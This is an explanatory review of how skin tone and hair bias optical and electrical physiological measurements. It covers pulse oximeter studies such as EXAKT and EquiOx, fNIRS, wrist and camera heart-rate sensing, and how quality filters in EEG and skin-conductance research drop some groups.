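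*Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement* (Blaney and Fantini, 2026) simulated this effect in a model finger. With LEDs whose light spread over 50 nanometres, the correct calibration curve depended on how much melanin the skin contained. With lasers, modelled as emitting a single wavelength, one curve fitted every skin tone. The LED error grew with more melanin, lower oxygen levels and a wider band. Real oximeter LEDs have bands of roughly 20 to 50 nanometres, so the main 50-nanometre example is at the upper end of that range.

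Some experimental evidence links skin pigmentation to pulse oximeter error. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha et al., 2025) reports that in live pigs, red-light absorption responded less to changes in oxygen when the skin was pigmented. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe et al., 2025) describes a pilot study in which a laser oximeter did not show the pigment error seen in the team's LED devices. The paper also acknowledges that readings vary a great deal between people, which limits what a pilot can establish.

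LED bandwidth may not be the whole cause. An earlier simulation by Al-Halawani and colleagues produced different calibration curves for different skin tones without including bandwidth. Blaney and Fantini suggest that the discrepancy may come from how that model treated pulsing blood, or that two separate effects add up. Their own simulation can't settle this because it shows only that bandwidth alone can cause an error in the right direction.

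### Weak pulses and lopsided calibration

The cancellation also doesn't account for noise. Melanin dims the light that reaches the detector, while the noise from the electronics stays the same, so the small dip becomes harder to measure. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, add that melanin lies in scattered clusters. A slight movement of the clip sends the light through a different amount of pigment, which changes R a little. Such noise makes readings vary more even when it doesn't shift their average.

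Poor blood flow shrinks the dip in detected light that an oximeter measures with each heartbeat. Clinicians gauge blood flow with the perfusion index, the size of the infrared dip as a percentage of the steady signal. Shock, cold hands and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure) can all lower the index. In *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry*, Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues (2024) tested two widely used hospital oximeters on 146 healthy volunteers. They lowered the volunteers' arterial oxygen saturation to as little as 68%, took 9,763 pairs of readings, and grouped the volunteers into light, medium and dark skin by Fitzpatrick type.

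The oximeters performed poorly on dark skin when perfusion was low. At a low perfusion index, they showed a reassuring 92% to 96% despite an arterial saturation below 88% in 1.1% of cases for light skin, 8.2% for medium and 21.1% for dark. Low perfusion biased readings upwards in all three groups, while falling oxygen did so only in the medium and dark groups. This is among the best evidence that pigment affects readings, because the volunteers were healthy and the team controlled their oxygen. It also suggests that a device could pass a test on volunteers with well-perfused hands and do much worse on intensive care patients with low perfusion.

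The mix of skin tones in the calibration sample determines how a pulse oximeter's error is divided between light-skinned and dark-skinned people. Benner and colleagues put the usual share of light-skinned volunteers at about 85%. Suppose that at the same arterial saturation a device reads 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light. If the manufacturer sets the curve so that the average error across such a sample is zero, readings will be 0.2 points too low for light-skinned people and 1.3 points too high for dark-skinned people. With equal numbers of each, readings would be 0.75 points too low for light-skinned people and 0.75 points too high for dark-skinned people. A more balanced sample divides the error more evenly, but the 1.5-point gap remains as long as the device uses the same curve for everyone.

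### What hospital records showed

Two American intensive care doctors, Tobin and Jubran, noticed the problem soon after oximeters became common. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (2022), they recall their 1990 study of patients on ventilators. The average error and its spread were each around 2 percentage points in White patients and more than 3 in Black patients. Keeping the reading at 92% ensured enough oxygen in the arteries for 91.7% of White patients but only half of Black patients. They recommended that manufacturers collect data from Black patients and improve the calibration, but thirty-one years later they knew of no manufacturer that had tried.

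The subject got wide attention only in 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They searched hospital records for oximeter readings of 92% to 96% and compared them with arterial samples. In one cohort they found occult hypoxemia, meaning a saturation below 88% hidden by a reassuring reading, in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. (*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, now includes these figures in its reading for instructors.)

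Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, looked for the same pattern in five American databases. They paired the first arterial sample from each of 87,971 hospital stays with the closest oximeter reading from the preceding five minutes. These stays came from 79,044 people, although the paper's summary lists them as 87,971 patients. Hidden hypoxemia occurred in 6.8% of Black patients and 4.9% of White patients. As oximeter readings fell, the risk reached 5% at a reading of 97% for Black patients, but not until 94% for White patients.

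The gap in Wong's study is much narrower than in Sjoding's, partly because the two teams defined cases differently. Wong's team included every reading of 88% or more, so a patient with a reading of 88% and a true saturation of 87% counted as a case, although the oximeter was off by only one point. Sjoding's definition required an error of more than four points.

Later studies mostly found errors in the same direction. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, found the pattern on general wards in the US veterans' health system, so it isn't confined to intensive care. Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, pooled earlier studies and found an average overestimate of 1.52 percentage points in Black participants, though they rated the certainty of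 that evidence as low.

It is less clear how much harm these errors cause. In Wong's data, 20.6% of Black patients with hidden hypoxemia died in hospital, compared with 14.7% of those without it. For White patients the figures were 26.1% and 15.0%. The association remained after adjustment for age, sex and organ failure. But damaged lungs can cause both low oxygen and death, and these records can't show how many patients would have lived if the oximeter had been right. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr et al., 2024) concluded that occult hypoxemia is likely more common in Black patients, but that there was insufficient evidence to determine whether its consequences differ by race.

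### EXAKT

The best evidence from patients comes from EXAKT, a study in 24 English intensive care units, reported in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026). The team tested five fingertip oximeter models that the National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to people with covid-19 for home use. All 903 patients were on ventilators, and the team deliberately recruited more people with darker skin than a random sample would contain.

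The procedure avoided several weaknesses of hospital records. For each routine arterial sample, staff put two of the five oximeters on fingers of the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and drew the blood at once. This gave 11,018 paired readings from 5,656 blood samples. The team measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer on the back of the hand, averaging four readings, and the main analysis used ITA as a continuous number and did not use race.

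All five devices read higher on darker skin. At the same arterial saturation, a patient with an ITA of −44° (dark) got a reading 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than a patient with an ITA of 46° (light), depending on the model. Every device also tended to read too low when saturation was high and too high when it was low. A well-oxygenated patient with dark skin could therefore get a more accurate reading than one with light skin. Below a certain saturation, which varied between devices, the higher reading on dark skin added to an overestimate.

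The most worrying result concerned patients whose arterial saturation was 92% or lower. NHS guidance told people at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, so a reading above 94% would have falsely reassured these patients. The rate of these readings ranged across devices from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. On each device, the rate was between 2.3 and 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. False alarms, however, were less common for darker skin.

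The oximeter model mattered at least as much as skin tone. Light-skinned patients had more missed cases on the device that performed worst for them than dark-skinned patients had on the device that performed best for them. A dataset that records SpO2 without naming the oximeter therefore omits one of the main facts a researcher needs to judge the error.

EXAKT provides little evidence on severe hypoxemia, since only 95 of the blood samples had a saturation below 88%. It tested cheap oximeters for home use, so the results may not apply to hospital monitors. The patients were also sicker than most people who use such oximeters at home. Many probably had poor blood flow in their fingers, which may have widened the gap in accuracy between skin tones.

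The percentages in these studies look comparable but have different denominators:

| Study | What the percentage counts | White or light skin | Black or dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues, one cohort | SaO2 below 88%, among readings of 92–96% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | SaO2 below 88%, among readings of 88% or more | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| Martin and colleagues (EXAKT) | Readings above 94%, among samples with SaO2 of 92% or less | 1.2–26.9% | 7.6–62.2% |

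### How one point becomes three times as many misses

A bias of 1.5 points can triple the number of missed cases, as an example with made-up values shows. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, and the oximeter's random error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. Staff respond if the reading is 94% or lower, and miss the case if it is higher. With no bias, a miss requires a random error of more than 3 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, which happens 6.7% of the time. If the oximeter reads 1.5 points too high on average, a miss requires a random error of only more than 1.5 points, or 0.75 standard deviations, which happens 22.7% of the time.

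The same shift protects a healthy patient from false alarms:

| True saturation | Wrong result | Bias of 0 | Bias of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | Missed: reading above 94% | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| 96% | False alarm: reading of 94% or lower | 15.9% | 4.0% |

Both rows match the direction of EXAKT's results. Misses rise because the 94% cut-off lies in the tail of the bell curve, where shifting the curve sideways greatly changes the area beyond the cut-off.

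The usual measure of oximeter accuracy barely registers such a change. Manufacturers report the accuracy root mean square (A_RMS), which combines the average error with its spread:

A_RMS = √(bias² + SD²)

In the illustration, A_RMS rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the misses more than triple. EXAKT found the same weakness in real devices. Scatter accounted for most of the devices' A_RMS. A_RMS showed no consistent pattern across skin tones, although the missed cases clearly did. Regulators have relied heavily on A_RMS.

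Wider scatter can also add to the misses. Seitz, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pulse Oximetry and Race in Critically Ill Adults*, point out that pigment may affect accuracy through bias, variance or both. Benner and colleagues applied a normal distribution to averages that Parr's team had pooled from recent studies. The mean error was 0.44 points for White patients and 1.16 for Black patients, with standard deviations of 3.80 and 4.48. At a reading of 94%, these values imply a 7% chance that a White patient's true saturation is below 88%, and a 14% chance for a Black patient. If only the mean error differed, the Black patient's chance would be about 10%, so the wider scatter adds about as much risk as the larger bias.

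Across all readings from 92% to 100% combined, Benner's model gives Black patients 2.1 times the risk of occult hypoxemia, compared with 1.84 times in the studies that Parr's team pooled. That's a good match for such a simple model, although the errors and the comparison figure come from the same review.

### Why EquiOx found low readings

EquiOx, a large American study, appears to contradict these findings. It followed 631 intensive care patients at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, where research staff at the bedside recorded 1,760 pairs of simultaneous oximeter and blood readings. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports a median error of −1.7 points, with a negative median in every skin colour group. The devices mostly read too low, which is safer than reading too high.

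EXAKT makes this less surprising. The median saturation in EquiOx was 98%, and the devices in EXAKT read low at high saturations too. Readings are also capped at 100%, so for a patient at 98%, an oximeter can read at most 2 points too high but many points too low.

After adjustment, readings were still 0.5 points higher in dark skin than in light skin, with skin colour measured by ITA. Patients with dark skin therefore had a smaller margin of safety. One reading in five was too high, and these readings were more common with dark pigment, Black race, low perfusion, low body temperature and true hypoxemia. Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025) reports that Carolyn Hendrickson, who led the study, suggested the gap probably widens at lower saturations. That would reconcile EquiOx with the hospital records, but the study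 had too few patients with low oxygen to test it.

The patients were also very ill. Three-quarters were on ventilators, 57% were receiving vasopressors, and the median perfusion index was 1, the threshold Gudelunas's team used for low perfusion. The A_RMS was 3.9. Hendrickson says in the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* that oximeter readings are much less certain in such patients than in the healthy volunteers in validation studies. These results come from a March 2025 conference presentation, which gave less detail than a full paper would.

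Not every recent study found a problem. Masimo, a large oximeter manufacturer, announced that its device was accurate in 50 intensive care patients of all skin tones, with no occult hypoxemia (Shryock, 2025, *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones*). Some devices may well be better than others, as EXAKT's results suggest. But finding no cases in 50 patients doesn't rule out a true rate of occult hypoxemia of about 6%, which is higher than the 4.9% that Wong's team found in White patients.

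### Objections to the evidence

Much of the early research used race as a stand-in for pigment, but EquiOx measured both. The gap between Black and White patients was 1 point, twice the gap between dark and light skin. Asian patients also differed from White patients by 1 point, which would be hard to explain by pigment alone. So some of the racial gap in hospital records may have other causes. But EXAKT and Gudelunas's team both found an effect of pigment without using race.

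Differences in health may contribute to the remaining gap. In EquiOx, readings that were too high were more common in patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, disease of the limb arteries or a history of tobacco use. If these conditions are more common in one racial group, that group will have more errors whatever its skin colour. *The impact of skin tone* adjusted for haemoglobin and hospital, but its authors accept that they couldn't account for every aspect of critical illness. Researchers can't assign skin colour at random, so much of the evidence about cause has to come from animal and laboratory experiments.

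An oximeter can also appear inaccurate when it and the blood test use different definitions of saturation. Oximeters estimate functional saturation, which leaves out haemoglobin that can't carry oxygen, such as haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide. Some blood tests report fractional saturation, which includes it. If 3% of a smoker's haemoglobin is bound to carbon monoxide and the functional saturation is 92%, the fractional saturation is 0.97 × 92, or 89.2%. A perfect oximeter then appears to read 2.8 points too high, which is larger than the skin tone effect in EXAKT. Gudelunas and colleagues list inconsistent use of the two definitions among the flaws of studies based on hospital records. EXAKT used functional saturation throughout, so the difference in definitions can't explain its results.

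A patient's oxygen level can also change in the minutes between the oximeter reading and the blood sample. This adds error, but it creates a racial gap only if the delay or the stability of oxygen levels differs between groups. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* allowed up to ten minutes between measurements, and the median delay was four minutes for both Black and White children. Oxygen levels could still have been less stable in one group. EXAKT and EquiOx largely avoid the problem because their staff took both measurements together.

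Tobin and Jubran, writing in *Annals of Intensive Care*, say that the error in Black patients is real, and attribute it to calibration data drawn largely from White people. Statisticians call the average error "bias" and its spread "precision", but Tobin and Jubran prefer "mean and standard deviation", because "bias" suggests that a device can be prejudiced. ICCN's *we have been auditing the wrong layer* (2026), a newsletter for intensive care staff, calls their article a "statistical critique" and wrongly reports that they attribute part of the apparent error to study design.

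In the exchange that followed in the journal, Ferrari, Quaresima and Scholkmann (2022), replying under the same main title, also agreed that the problem needed urgent correction and called for manufacturers to release their calibration algorithms and data. In their response, *Unreliable pulse oximetry in dark-skin patients* (2022), Tobin and Jubran noted that manufacturers had already found ways to handle abnormal forms of haemoglobin, and saw no reason why they couldn't do the same for skin pigmentation.

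The hospital records are still open to a serious statistical objection. Clinicians choose who gets an arterial sample, and their choices can create an apparent gap between groups even if the oximeter works equally well on everyone. Suppose it misses 1 in 10 patients with low oxygen and never raises a false alarm. If 100 of the 1,000 patients sampled in one group have low oxygen, 910 get a normal reading and 10 of those readings are wrong, or 1.1%. If 200 of the 1,000 sampled in another group have low oxygen, 20 of 820 normal readings are wrong, or 2.4%. The device's error rate appears twice as high in the second group only because more of its patients have low oxygen.

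This worry is realistic for Wong's data. Staff took an arterial sample in 5.6% of White patients' hospital stays and 2.8% of Black patients'. If they sampled Black patients only when the illness was more obvious, the sampled Black patients would have had lower oxygen to begin with. However, Wong's team reports similar scores for heart and lung failure across the groups. EXAKT avoids the problem by comparing patients at the same arterial saturation, so it doesn't matter whether one group has more low values. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review by EXAKT's lead author, found that nearly all the studies of past records reported an effect of skin tone or race, but only half of the 18 prospective studies in patients did. Selection may have inflated the estimates from past records, but small samples and crude skin tone scales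 may equally have hidden the effect in some of the prospective studies.

The uneven sampling also affects datasets built from hospital records, because only an arterial sample can show that an SpO2 reading is wrong. In the hospitals that Wong's team studied, a Black patient's stay was half as likely as a White patient's to include an arterial sample. Researchers who keep only patients with both measurements get better labels but lose Black patients at a higher rate, while those who keep everyone have to rely on the oximeter for most patients.

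## Brain imaging with light, wrist sensors and cameras

fNIRS, the PPG sensors in watches, and cameras that detect a pulse in video of a face all use light. They can both exclude people from datasets, as EEG caps mostly do, and measure them inaccurately, as pulse oximeters mostly do. If hair or pigment weakens the light, researchers may discard the recording as noise, or keep it without noticing that it's wrong. There is good evidence that hair disrupts fNIRS. The evidence on skin tone is mixed for wrist sensors and hard to gather for cameras, because the public datasets of face video contain so few dark-skinned people.

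### How fNIRS loses light

An fNIRS cap holds small light sources and detectors, called optodes, against the scalp. Near-infrared light from a source scatters through the skull and the surface of the brain, and some of it comes back out at a detector about 3 cm away. Active brain areas receive more oxygen-rich blood, which changes how much light reaches the detector.

The light passes through the hair twice, on its way into the head and on its way out. Kwasa and colleagues put the loss from thick, dark hair at 20% to 50%. Hair colour matters here, unlike in EEG, because dark hair absorbs more light than fair hair. Bulky hair also pushes the optode away from the scalp. A technician can move the hair aside, but coarse hair tends to spring back, and in recordings longer than a few minutes it may shift the optode or cover it again.

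Melanin in the skin absorbs some of the light that gets through. This should matter less than it sounds, because fNIRS measures only changes from a baseline. The software computes the change in absorption from the light intensity at baseline and the intensity now:

ΔA = ln(I_baseline / I_now)

If hair and melanin let through a constant fraction m of the light, m cancels:

ln((m × I_baseline) / (m × I_now)) = ln(I_baseline / I_now)

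A pulse oximeter's ratio removes most of melanin's effect in much the same way, but the cancellation is incomplete in both devices. If hair moves during a brain recording, the amount of light it blocks changes, which can look like a change in blood oxygen. The detector's own noise also doesn't fall when less light reaches it, so small brain responses become harder to see.

Another error can enter when the software converts absorption into an amount of haemoglobin. For a single light-absorbing substance, the conversion is

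change in concentration = ΔA / (ε × d × F)

where ε is how strongly the substance absorbs light, d is the distance between source and detector, and F is how many times longer than d the light's winding path is. Researchers usually use the same F for everyone, such as 6. Kwasa and colleagues argue that melanin shortens the effective path. If F were really 5.4 for a dark-skinned participant (an invented figure), a researcher using 6 would underestimate the change by 10% and could mistake it for a weaker brain response.

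The size of this error in fNIRS was still unknown when Kwasa's team wrote in 2023, and few fNIRS papers record skin tone. The team expected the error to be smaller than in cerebral oximeters, which use similar optics to estimate the absolute oxygen level in the brain. One simulation of those devices produced errors of up to 15% when oxygen was low.

### A study that turned nobody away for their hair

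Most fNIRS datasets can't show how many people hair excludes, because those people aren't in the data. Kothe, Hanada and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *On decoding of rapid motor imagery in a diverse population* by accepting participants regardless of their hair. They recruited mainly through a Craigslist advert. Participants wore a headset with more than 3,000 channels over the brain areas that control movement, and imagined tapping the fingers of their left or right hand for two seconds. If the experimenter couldn't get a good signal after 20 to 30 minutes of adjustment, the session went ahead anyway.

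The team kept 61 sessions from 32 people and gave each a quality score from 0 to 1. They set the bar at just 0.02, which separated off a cluster of very poor recordings. Even this lenient quality filter changed who was in the dataset:

| Participants | Sessions recorded | Sessions above the bar | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33 | 25 | 24% |
| All others | 28 | 9 | 68% |

The share of sessions from participants who weren't White fell from 46% to 26%. Some people came two or three times, so the sessions aren't independent. But for all except one participant, the sessions were either all above the threshold or all below it, which suggests a lasting characteristic of the person rather than a chance poor fit. Only four participants were Black, too few to give a reliable rate for Black people alone.

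Longer, darker and denser hair were each associated with worse signals, and together these traits accounted for about 39% of the variation in signal quality. In a separate analysis, age alone accounted for 35%. People over 50 had much better signals than people under 30, probably because their hair was thinner and greyer, and men had better signals than women. A lab that filters on signal quality may therefore lose young people and women as well as people of colour. The questionnaire didn't cover curl or skin tone, so the study can't show how much of the ethnic gap came from either.

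The best model identified the imagined hand correctly 59% of the time in sessions above the threshold, but only 50% in those below it, which is no better than guessing. Adding the poor sessions to the training data also made the model worse on the good ones. The two-second task was deliberately hard, though, and the headset was hard to fit. Its optodes had short, flat tips and sat on rigid tiles, so an experimenter couldn't work each one through the hair separately. Simpler headsets may well exclude fewer people.

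### Preparing hair for fNIRS

Simmons and colleagues focused on managing hair rather than redesigning the headset. They used a 44-channel cap on 19 Black participants, eight of them children. They started with the least intrusive methods, such as moving hair aside with a lighted crochet hook or pressing the optodes down with stiffer springs, a chin strap or a beanie. If those weren't enough, they gelled short hair flat, pinned long hair out of the way, or braided cornrows so that the optodes sat on the partings. Preparation took between 30 minutes and three hours.

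The number of usable channels rose by 50% on average among the 13 participants with readings from before and after preparation. In adults, the team prepared only the right half of the head, so the two halves could be compared. The prepared half had about five more channels rated excellent and six fewer rated poor, out of roughly 22. All but one participant ended up with data that met the usual criteria for inclusion.

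Participants who arrived with loose hair gained the most. Three adults with box braids and one with locs gained almost nothing, with between 5% fewer and 5% more usable channels on the prepared side than on the other. Small two-strand twists were easier to work with because the team could separate them and braid them into larger sections. One child was too nervous to let a stranger do her hair, so her parent braided it at home after a video call, and some of the braids ended up directly under the optodes.

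These results show that preparation can help, but the sample was small. The adults were friends, relatives and colleagues of the lead author, and may have been more patient than strangers. The team rated the channels during set-up and, for the adults, didn't check whether the improvement lasted through a full session. Gains also seemed smaller towards the back of the head, where hair is often thicker. Better contact also doesn't reduce the amount of light that melanin absorbs.

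### Heart rate and blood pressure at the wrist

A watch usually shines green light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Green is used because haemoglobin absorbs it strongly, which makes the pulse easier to detect. Melanin also absorbs green strongly, so one would expect watches to do worse on dark skin.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether heart rate sensors are less accurate on darker skin. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG*, a review by Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026), reports that several studies found larger heart rate errors in people with darker skin. But when Bent and colleagues tested six commercial wearables, they found no significant effect of skin tone on heart rate error. Movement had a clearer effect, with errors about 30% higher during activity than at rest.

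Both results could be right. A watch needs only the timing of each pulse to count heartbeats, and it can find the beats in a pulse wave that is half as tall. Weaker light should cause errors only when noise hides the beats, which depends on how bright the LEDs are, how much the wearer moves and how dark the skin is. The result may also depend on how researchers treat missing readings. If a watch shows no number for some people and the analysis skips the gaps, the watch can look equally accurate for everyone even though it works less often for some. Potail and colleagues want studies to report how many readings the device rejected or failed to produce.

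Blood pressure is harder to estimate because a PPG sensor doesn't measure it directly. The software infers it from the height and shape of the pulse wave or from how long the wave takes to arrive. Pigment that barely affects the timing of the beats might still distort the wave's height or shape. A slightly distorted beat can pass the quality filter and give a believable but wrong blood pressure.

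Potail and colleagues conclude that skin tone is a plausible source of error in cuffless blood pressure measurement, but that nobody has demonstrated a bias. That seems fair. Most of these devices need calibration against an ordinary cuff, which might remove part of any error that stays constant for each wearer. To find out, researchers would need repeated reference readings over weeks or months, several types of device, and a record of each person's skin tone. Potail's team knows of no public dataset that has all three.

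### Two wrist datasets and their gaps

In *WildPPG*, Meier, Demirel and Holz (2024) aimed to capture conditions that laboratory datasets miss. Sixteen people wore sensors on the forehead, chest, wrist and ankle during a day trip from Zurich to Jungfraujoch, a railway station about 3,460 metres up in the Alps. They climbed stairs, ate lunch, and walked through snow and an ice cave. Electrodes on the chest recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), which gave the true heart rate. The recordings averaged 13.5 hours per person.

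All 16 participants in Meier and colleagues' dataset had Fitzpatrick skin types 1 to 3. The best algorithm the team tested had an average error of 8.4 beats per minute at the wrist. A developer could use the dataset to cut that error to 2 beats per minute without learning how the algorithm performs on skin types 4 to 6. The team recorded the skin types and listed the narrow range as a limitation, so anyone using the data can at least see the gap.

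A much larger dataset has no skin tone information. Levchenko, Avvakumova and Smorodnikova (2026), in *Passive wearable physiology tracks a state-level material-hardship gradient in resting heart rate*, analysed 19.1 million readings from 18,734 American users of the health app Welltory, which employs the team. About 98% of the readings came from Apple Watches. Users in states where more people lacked health insurance, food security or stable housing tended to have higher heart rates. After adjustment for health, age and other state characteristics, the rank correlation between hardship and heart rate across 41 states was 0.74. Users in the five states with the most hardship averaged only 1.33 beats per minute more than users in the five with the least.

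Those 19.1 million readings had already passed quality control, and a user needed at least 20 daytime readings to count towards a state's average. If readings from dark-skinned users failed more often, more of these users would fall short of 20 and be left out. States would then lose different proportions of their users, which could distort the map even if heart rates were the same everywhere. Levchenko and colleagues raise this problem but say they can't test for it without data on race or skin tone.

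The team adjusted for each state's racial composition, and the correlation hardly changed. Black and Hispanic population shares were also nearly unrelated to hardship, so missing dark-skinned users probably don't explain the whole pattern. But the team can't tell from a state's racial composition which users the quality filter removed. The sample of 18,734 people allows them to estimate a difference of about one beat per minute, but it doesn't show whether the watch worked equally well on everyone.

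### Finding a pulse in video

Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the face, and an ordinary webcam can pick this up. McDuff (2021), in *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs*, gives a model of what the camera records. In simplified form, it is

recorded colour = light × (reflection from the surface + reflection from within the skin) + camera noise

The colour change comes from light that has travelled through the skin and its blood vessels. Melanin absorbs some of this light, but the shine from the skin's surface and the noise in the camera stay about the same. On dark skin, the pulse signal is therefore weaker relative to the shine and noise.

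A typical camera stores each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255. If a heartbeat changes the brightness of the skin by 0.5%, a pixel with a value of 130 should change by 0.65, and one with a value of 20 by only 0.1. Software can recover changes smaller than one by averaging thousands of pixels, but the signal from a darker face is still weaker. McDuff compared face photographs from several countries and found that skin pixels from the UK, Germany and Australia clustered near the middle of the range, while those from Mali, Nigeria and Jamaica lay closer to zero. McDuff attributes this partly to manufacturers, who have often tuned their cameras for customers with lighter skin.

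Very light skin can also make the pulse hard to measure with a camera. In strong light, a pale face may push pixels to their maximum value of 255, where they stay regardless of the pulse. Lowering the exposure solves this, but a setting that suits a very pale face makes a dark face even darker. It is less clear how often saturation spoils recordings of pale people in practice.

The software also has to find the face before it can measure anything. McDuff warns that face detection tools often have biases of their own. If the software misses a person's face, it takes no reading, so a camera system can exclude some dark-skinned people and misread others.

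### Who is in the camera datasets

Mishra (2026), in *SAMA*, tested a new way of estimating heart rate from video on 218 recordings from five public datasets. The method, also called SAMA, needs no training data. The recordings came from 111 people:

| Dataset | People | Type of recording | Skin type labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBFC-rPPG | 42 | Webcam | None |
| PURE | 10 | Machine-vision camera | None |
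| SUMS | 10 | Recovery from exercise at high altitude | None |
| M3PD | 47 | Heart patients holding a phone | None |
| MMPD (part of the dataset) | 2 | Phone video in varied light and movement | Fitzpatrick III and IV |

Almost none of these people had dark skin, and only two had skin type labels. The average error was 5.5 beats per minute for the person with type III skin and 10.2 for the person with type IV, but they also differed in other ways and in their recording conditions, so the comparison can't show much about skin type. Mishra had only two participants from MMPD, so these results don't describe the full dataset.

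Mishra then tried to recover the missing information by computing each person's ITA from the colour of their face in the video. The results ranged from −90° to 94°, a far wider range than Lipnick's team had measured on real skin in San Francisco. The participants in PURE are light-skinned, but their median ITA was −46°, which counts as dark, because the videos were dim. Underexposure lowers L*, the lightness value in the ITA formula, so light skin in a dim video can have the same ITA as dark skin.

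The camera's white balance shifts the values too, and without a reference colour in the picture, nobody can tell skin colour apart from lighting. Mishra concludes that researchers must measure skin tone with an instrument during recording, because they can't recover it from the video afterwards.

SAMA gives a confidence score for each ten-second stretch of video. When Mishra withheld the least confident 20% of readings, the average error fell from 4.06 to 2.33 beats per minute. If dark skin lowers the confidence score, an app that did the same would withhold more readings from dark-skinned users. We can't tell from these datasets whether this would happen, because they lack skin tone data.

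## How data cleaning removes people and hides the loss

Most labs that record physiological signals use a quality filter to discard unreliable data, much as an app might withhold its least reliable heart rate readings. Labs need these filters because noise from one loose electrode can drown out the faint voltages from the brain. But if one group's recordings are noisier on average, a filter will discard more of that group's data, even if its criteria don't include hair or skin. Modest losses at several stages compound into a large one, and papers seldom give enough detail for readers to work out who is missing.

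### How a quality filter works

EEG software usually starts by looking for bad channels, electrodes whose signals are flat, very noisy or unlike their neighbours'. It can drop a bad channel or replace its signal with an estimate from nearby electrodes, which is called interpolation. Interpolation keeps the person in the dataset, but the filled-in channel contains no new measurement. If thick hair spoils several electrodes at the back of the head, the cleaned file can still show a full set of channels there.

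The software then cuts the recording into short segments and discards those with implausibly large voltages, which a blink or a tug on a cable can cause. Fakorede and colleagues, for example, rejected the one-second segment around a sound if any channel went beyond ±100 microvolts.

The "any channel" rule discards more data from people with even a few poor contacts. Suppose each of eight electrodes has a 1% chance of crossing the limit in a given segment, independently of the others. The chance of keeping the segment is 0.99⁸, or 92%. If three of the eight electrodes rest on braids and cross the limit 10% of the time, the chance falls to 0.99⁵ × 0.90³, or 69%. The rule also becomes stricter as electrodes are added. With 64 good electrodes, only 53% of segments would be kept.

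Many researchers also set a minimum for the whole recording. A study that requires 75% of segments to be clean would drop the person with braids, including the 69% of their data that passed. Some teams apply a minimum before they start, as in the Ethiopian study that waited for 26 good channels before recording.

*Pediatric resting EEG collection, preprocessing, and analysis*, a systematic review of studies published between 2011 and 2023, found substantial variation in how teams clean their recordings. Two teams could therefore start with the same raw files and end up with different people in their datasets.

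### Who fails the filter

In *Fostering inclusion in EEG measures of pediatric brain activity*, Adams and colleagues expect scalp braids to make a child's recording more likely to exceed the limits for interpolation and segment rejection, and the child's data more likely to be dropped from the analysis. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and they note that studies seldom break down their data loss by race.

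The EEG studies that have compared rejection rates found little difference. Lewendon and colleagues found no more rejected data among Black participants than among White ones. Fakorede's study compared White participants with participants from underrepresented groups. Both groups lost under 1% of their segments while seated. While standing, the White participants lost 15.9% and the participants from underrepresented groups lost 19.7%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

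In both of Fakorede's groups, people lost an average of about 9 out of 50 segments while standing. The standard deviation was about 15, so a few people probably lost most of their segments while many lost almost none. A rule requiring a minimum number of clean segments would have dropped those few people entirely. The study's setup also made rejection less likely, because it used only eight electrodes and ran software to reduce bursts of noise before rejecting any segments.

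The evidence of unequal rejection is clearer in research on skin conductance. Electrodes on the hand pass a tiny current through the skin, which conducts better when the person sweats, so the reading rises with fear or surprise. In a fear conditioning experiment, participants learn that one picture comes with a mild electric shock and another doesn't. Some people's readings show almost no response even to the shock, and researchers often label these people "non-responders" and leave them out.

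Kredlow, Pineles and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of skin conductance in African American and Non-African American participants*, re-examined five fear conditioning samples from four laboratories and found that 24.3% of African American participants met the criteria for exclusion, compared with 14.3% of other participants. Across samples, the rates ranged from 0% to 48.3% for African American participants and from 4.3% to 24.2% for the others.

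Differences in the rules may explain some of that spread. *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions*, a review of fear conditioning research, found 16 papers that defined and excluded non-responders. The smallest response that counted ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 microsiemens, a unit of conductance, and some teams judged by eye. The papers also differed on which stimulus a person had to respond to and in how many trials. Someone whose responses measured 0.03 microsiemens could be a valid participant in one lab and a non-responder in another.

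Bradford, DeFalco and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Signals Are Being Amplified?*, say it is unclear whether technical limits alone make skin conductance signals smaller in Black participants. Early research suggested differences in sweat glands, skin thickness and the salt content of sweat, but most of those studies compared racial categories and weren't designed to isolate physical traits.

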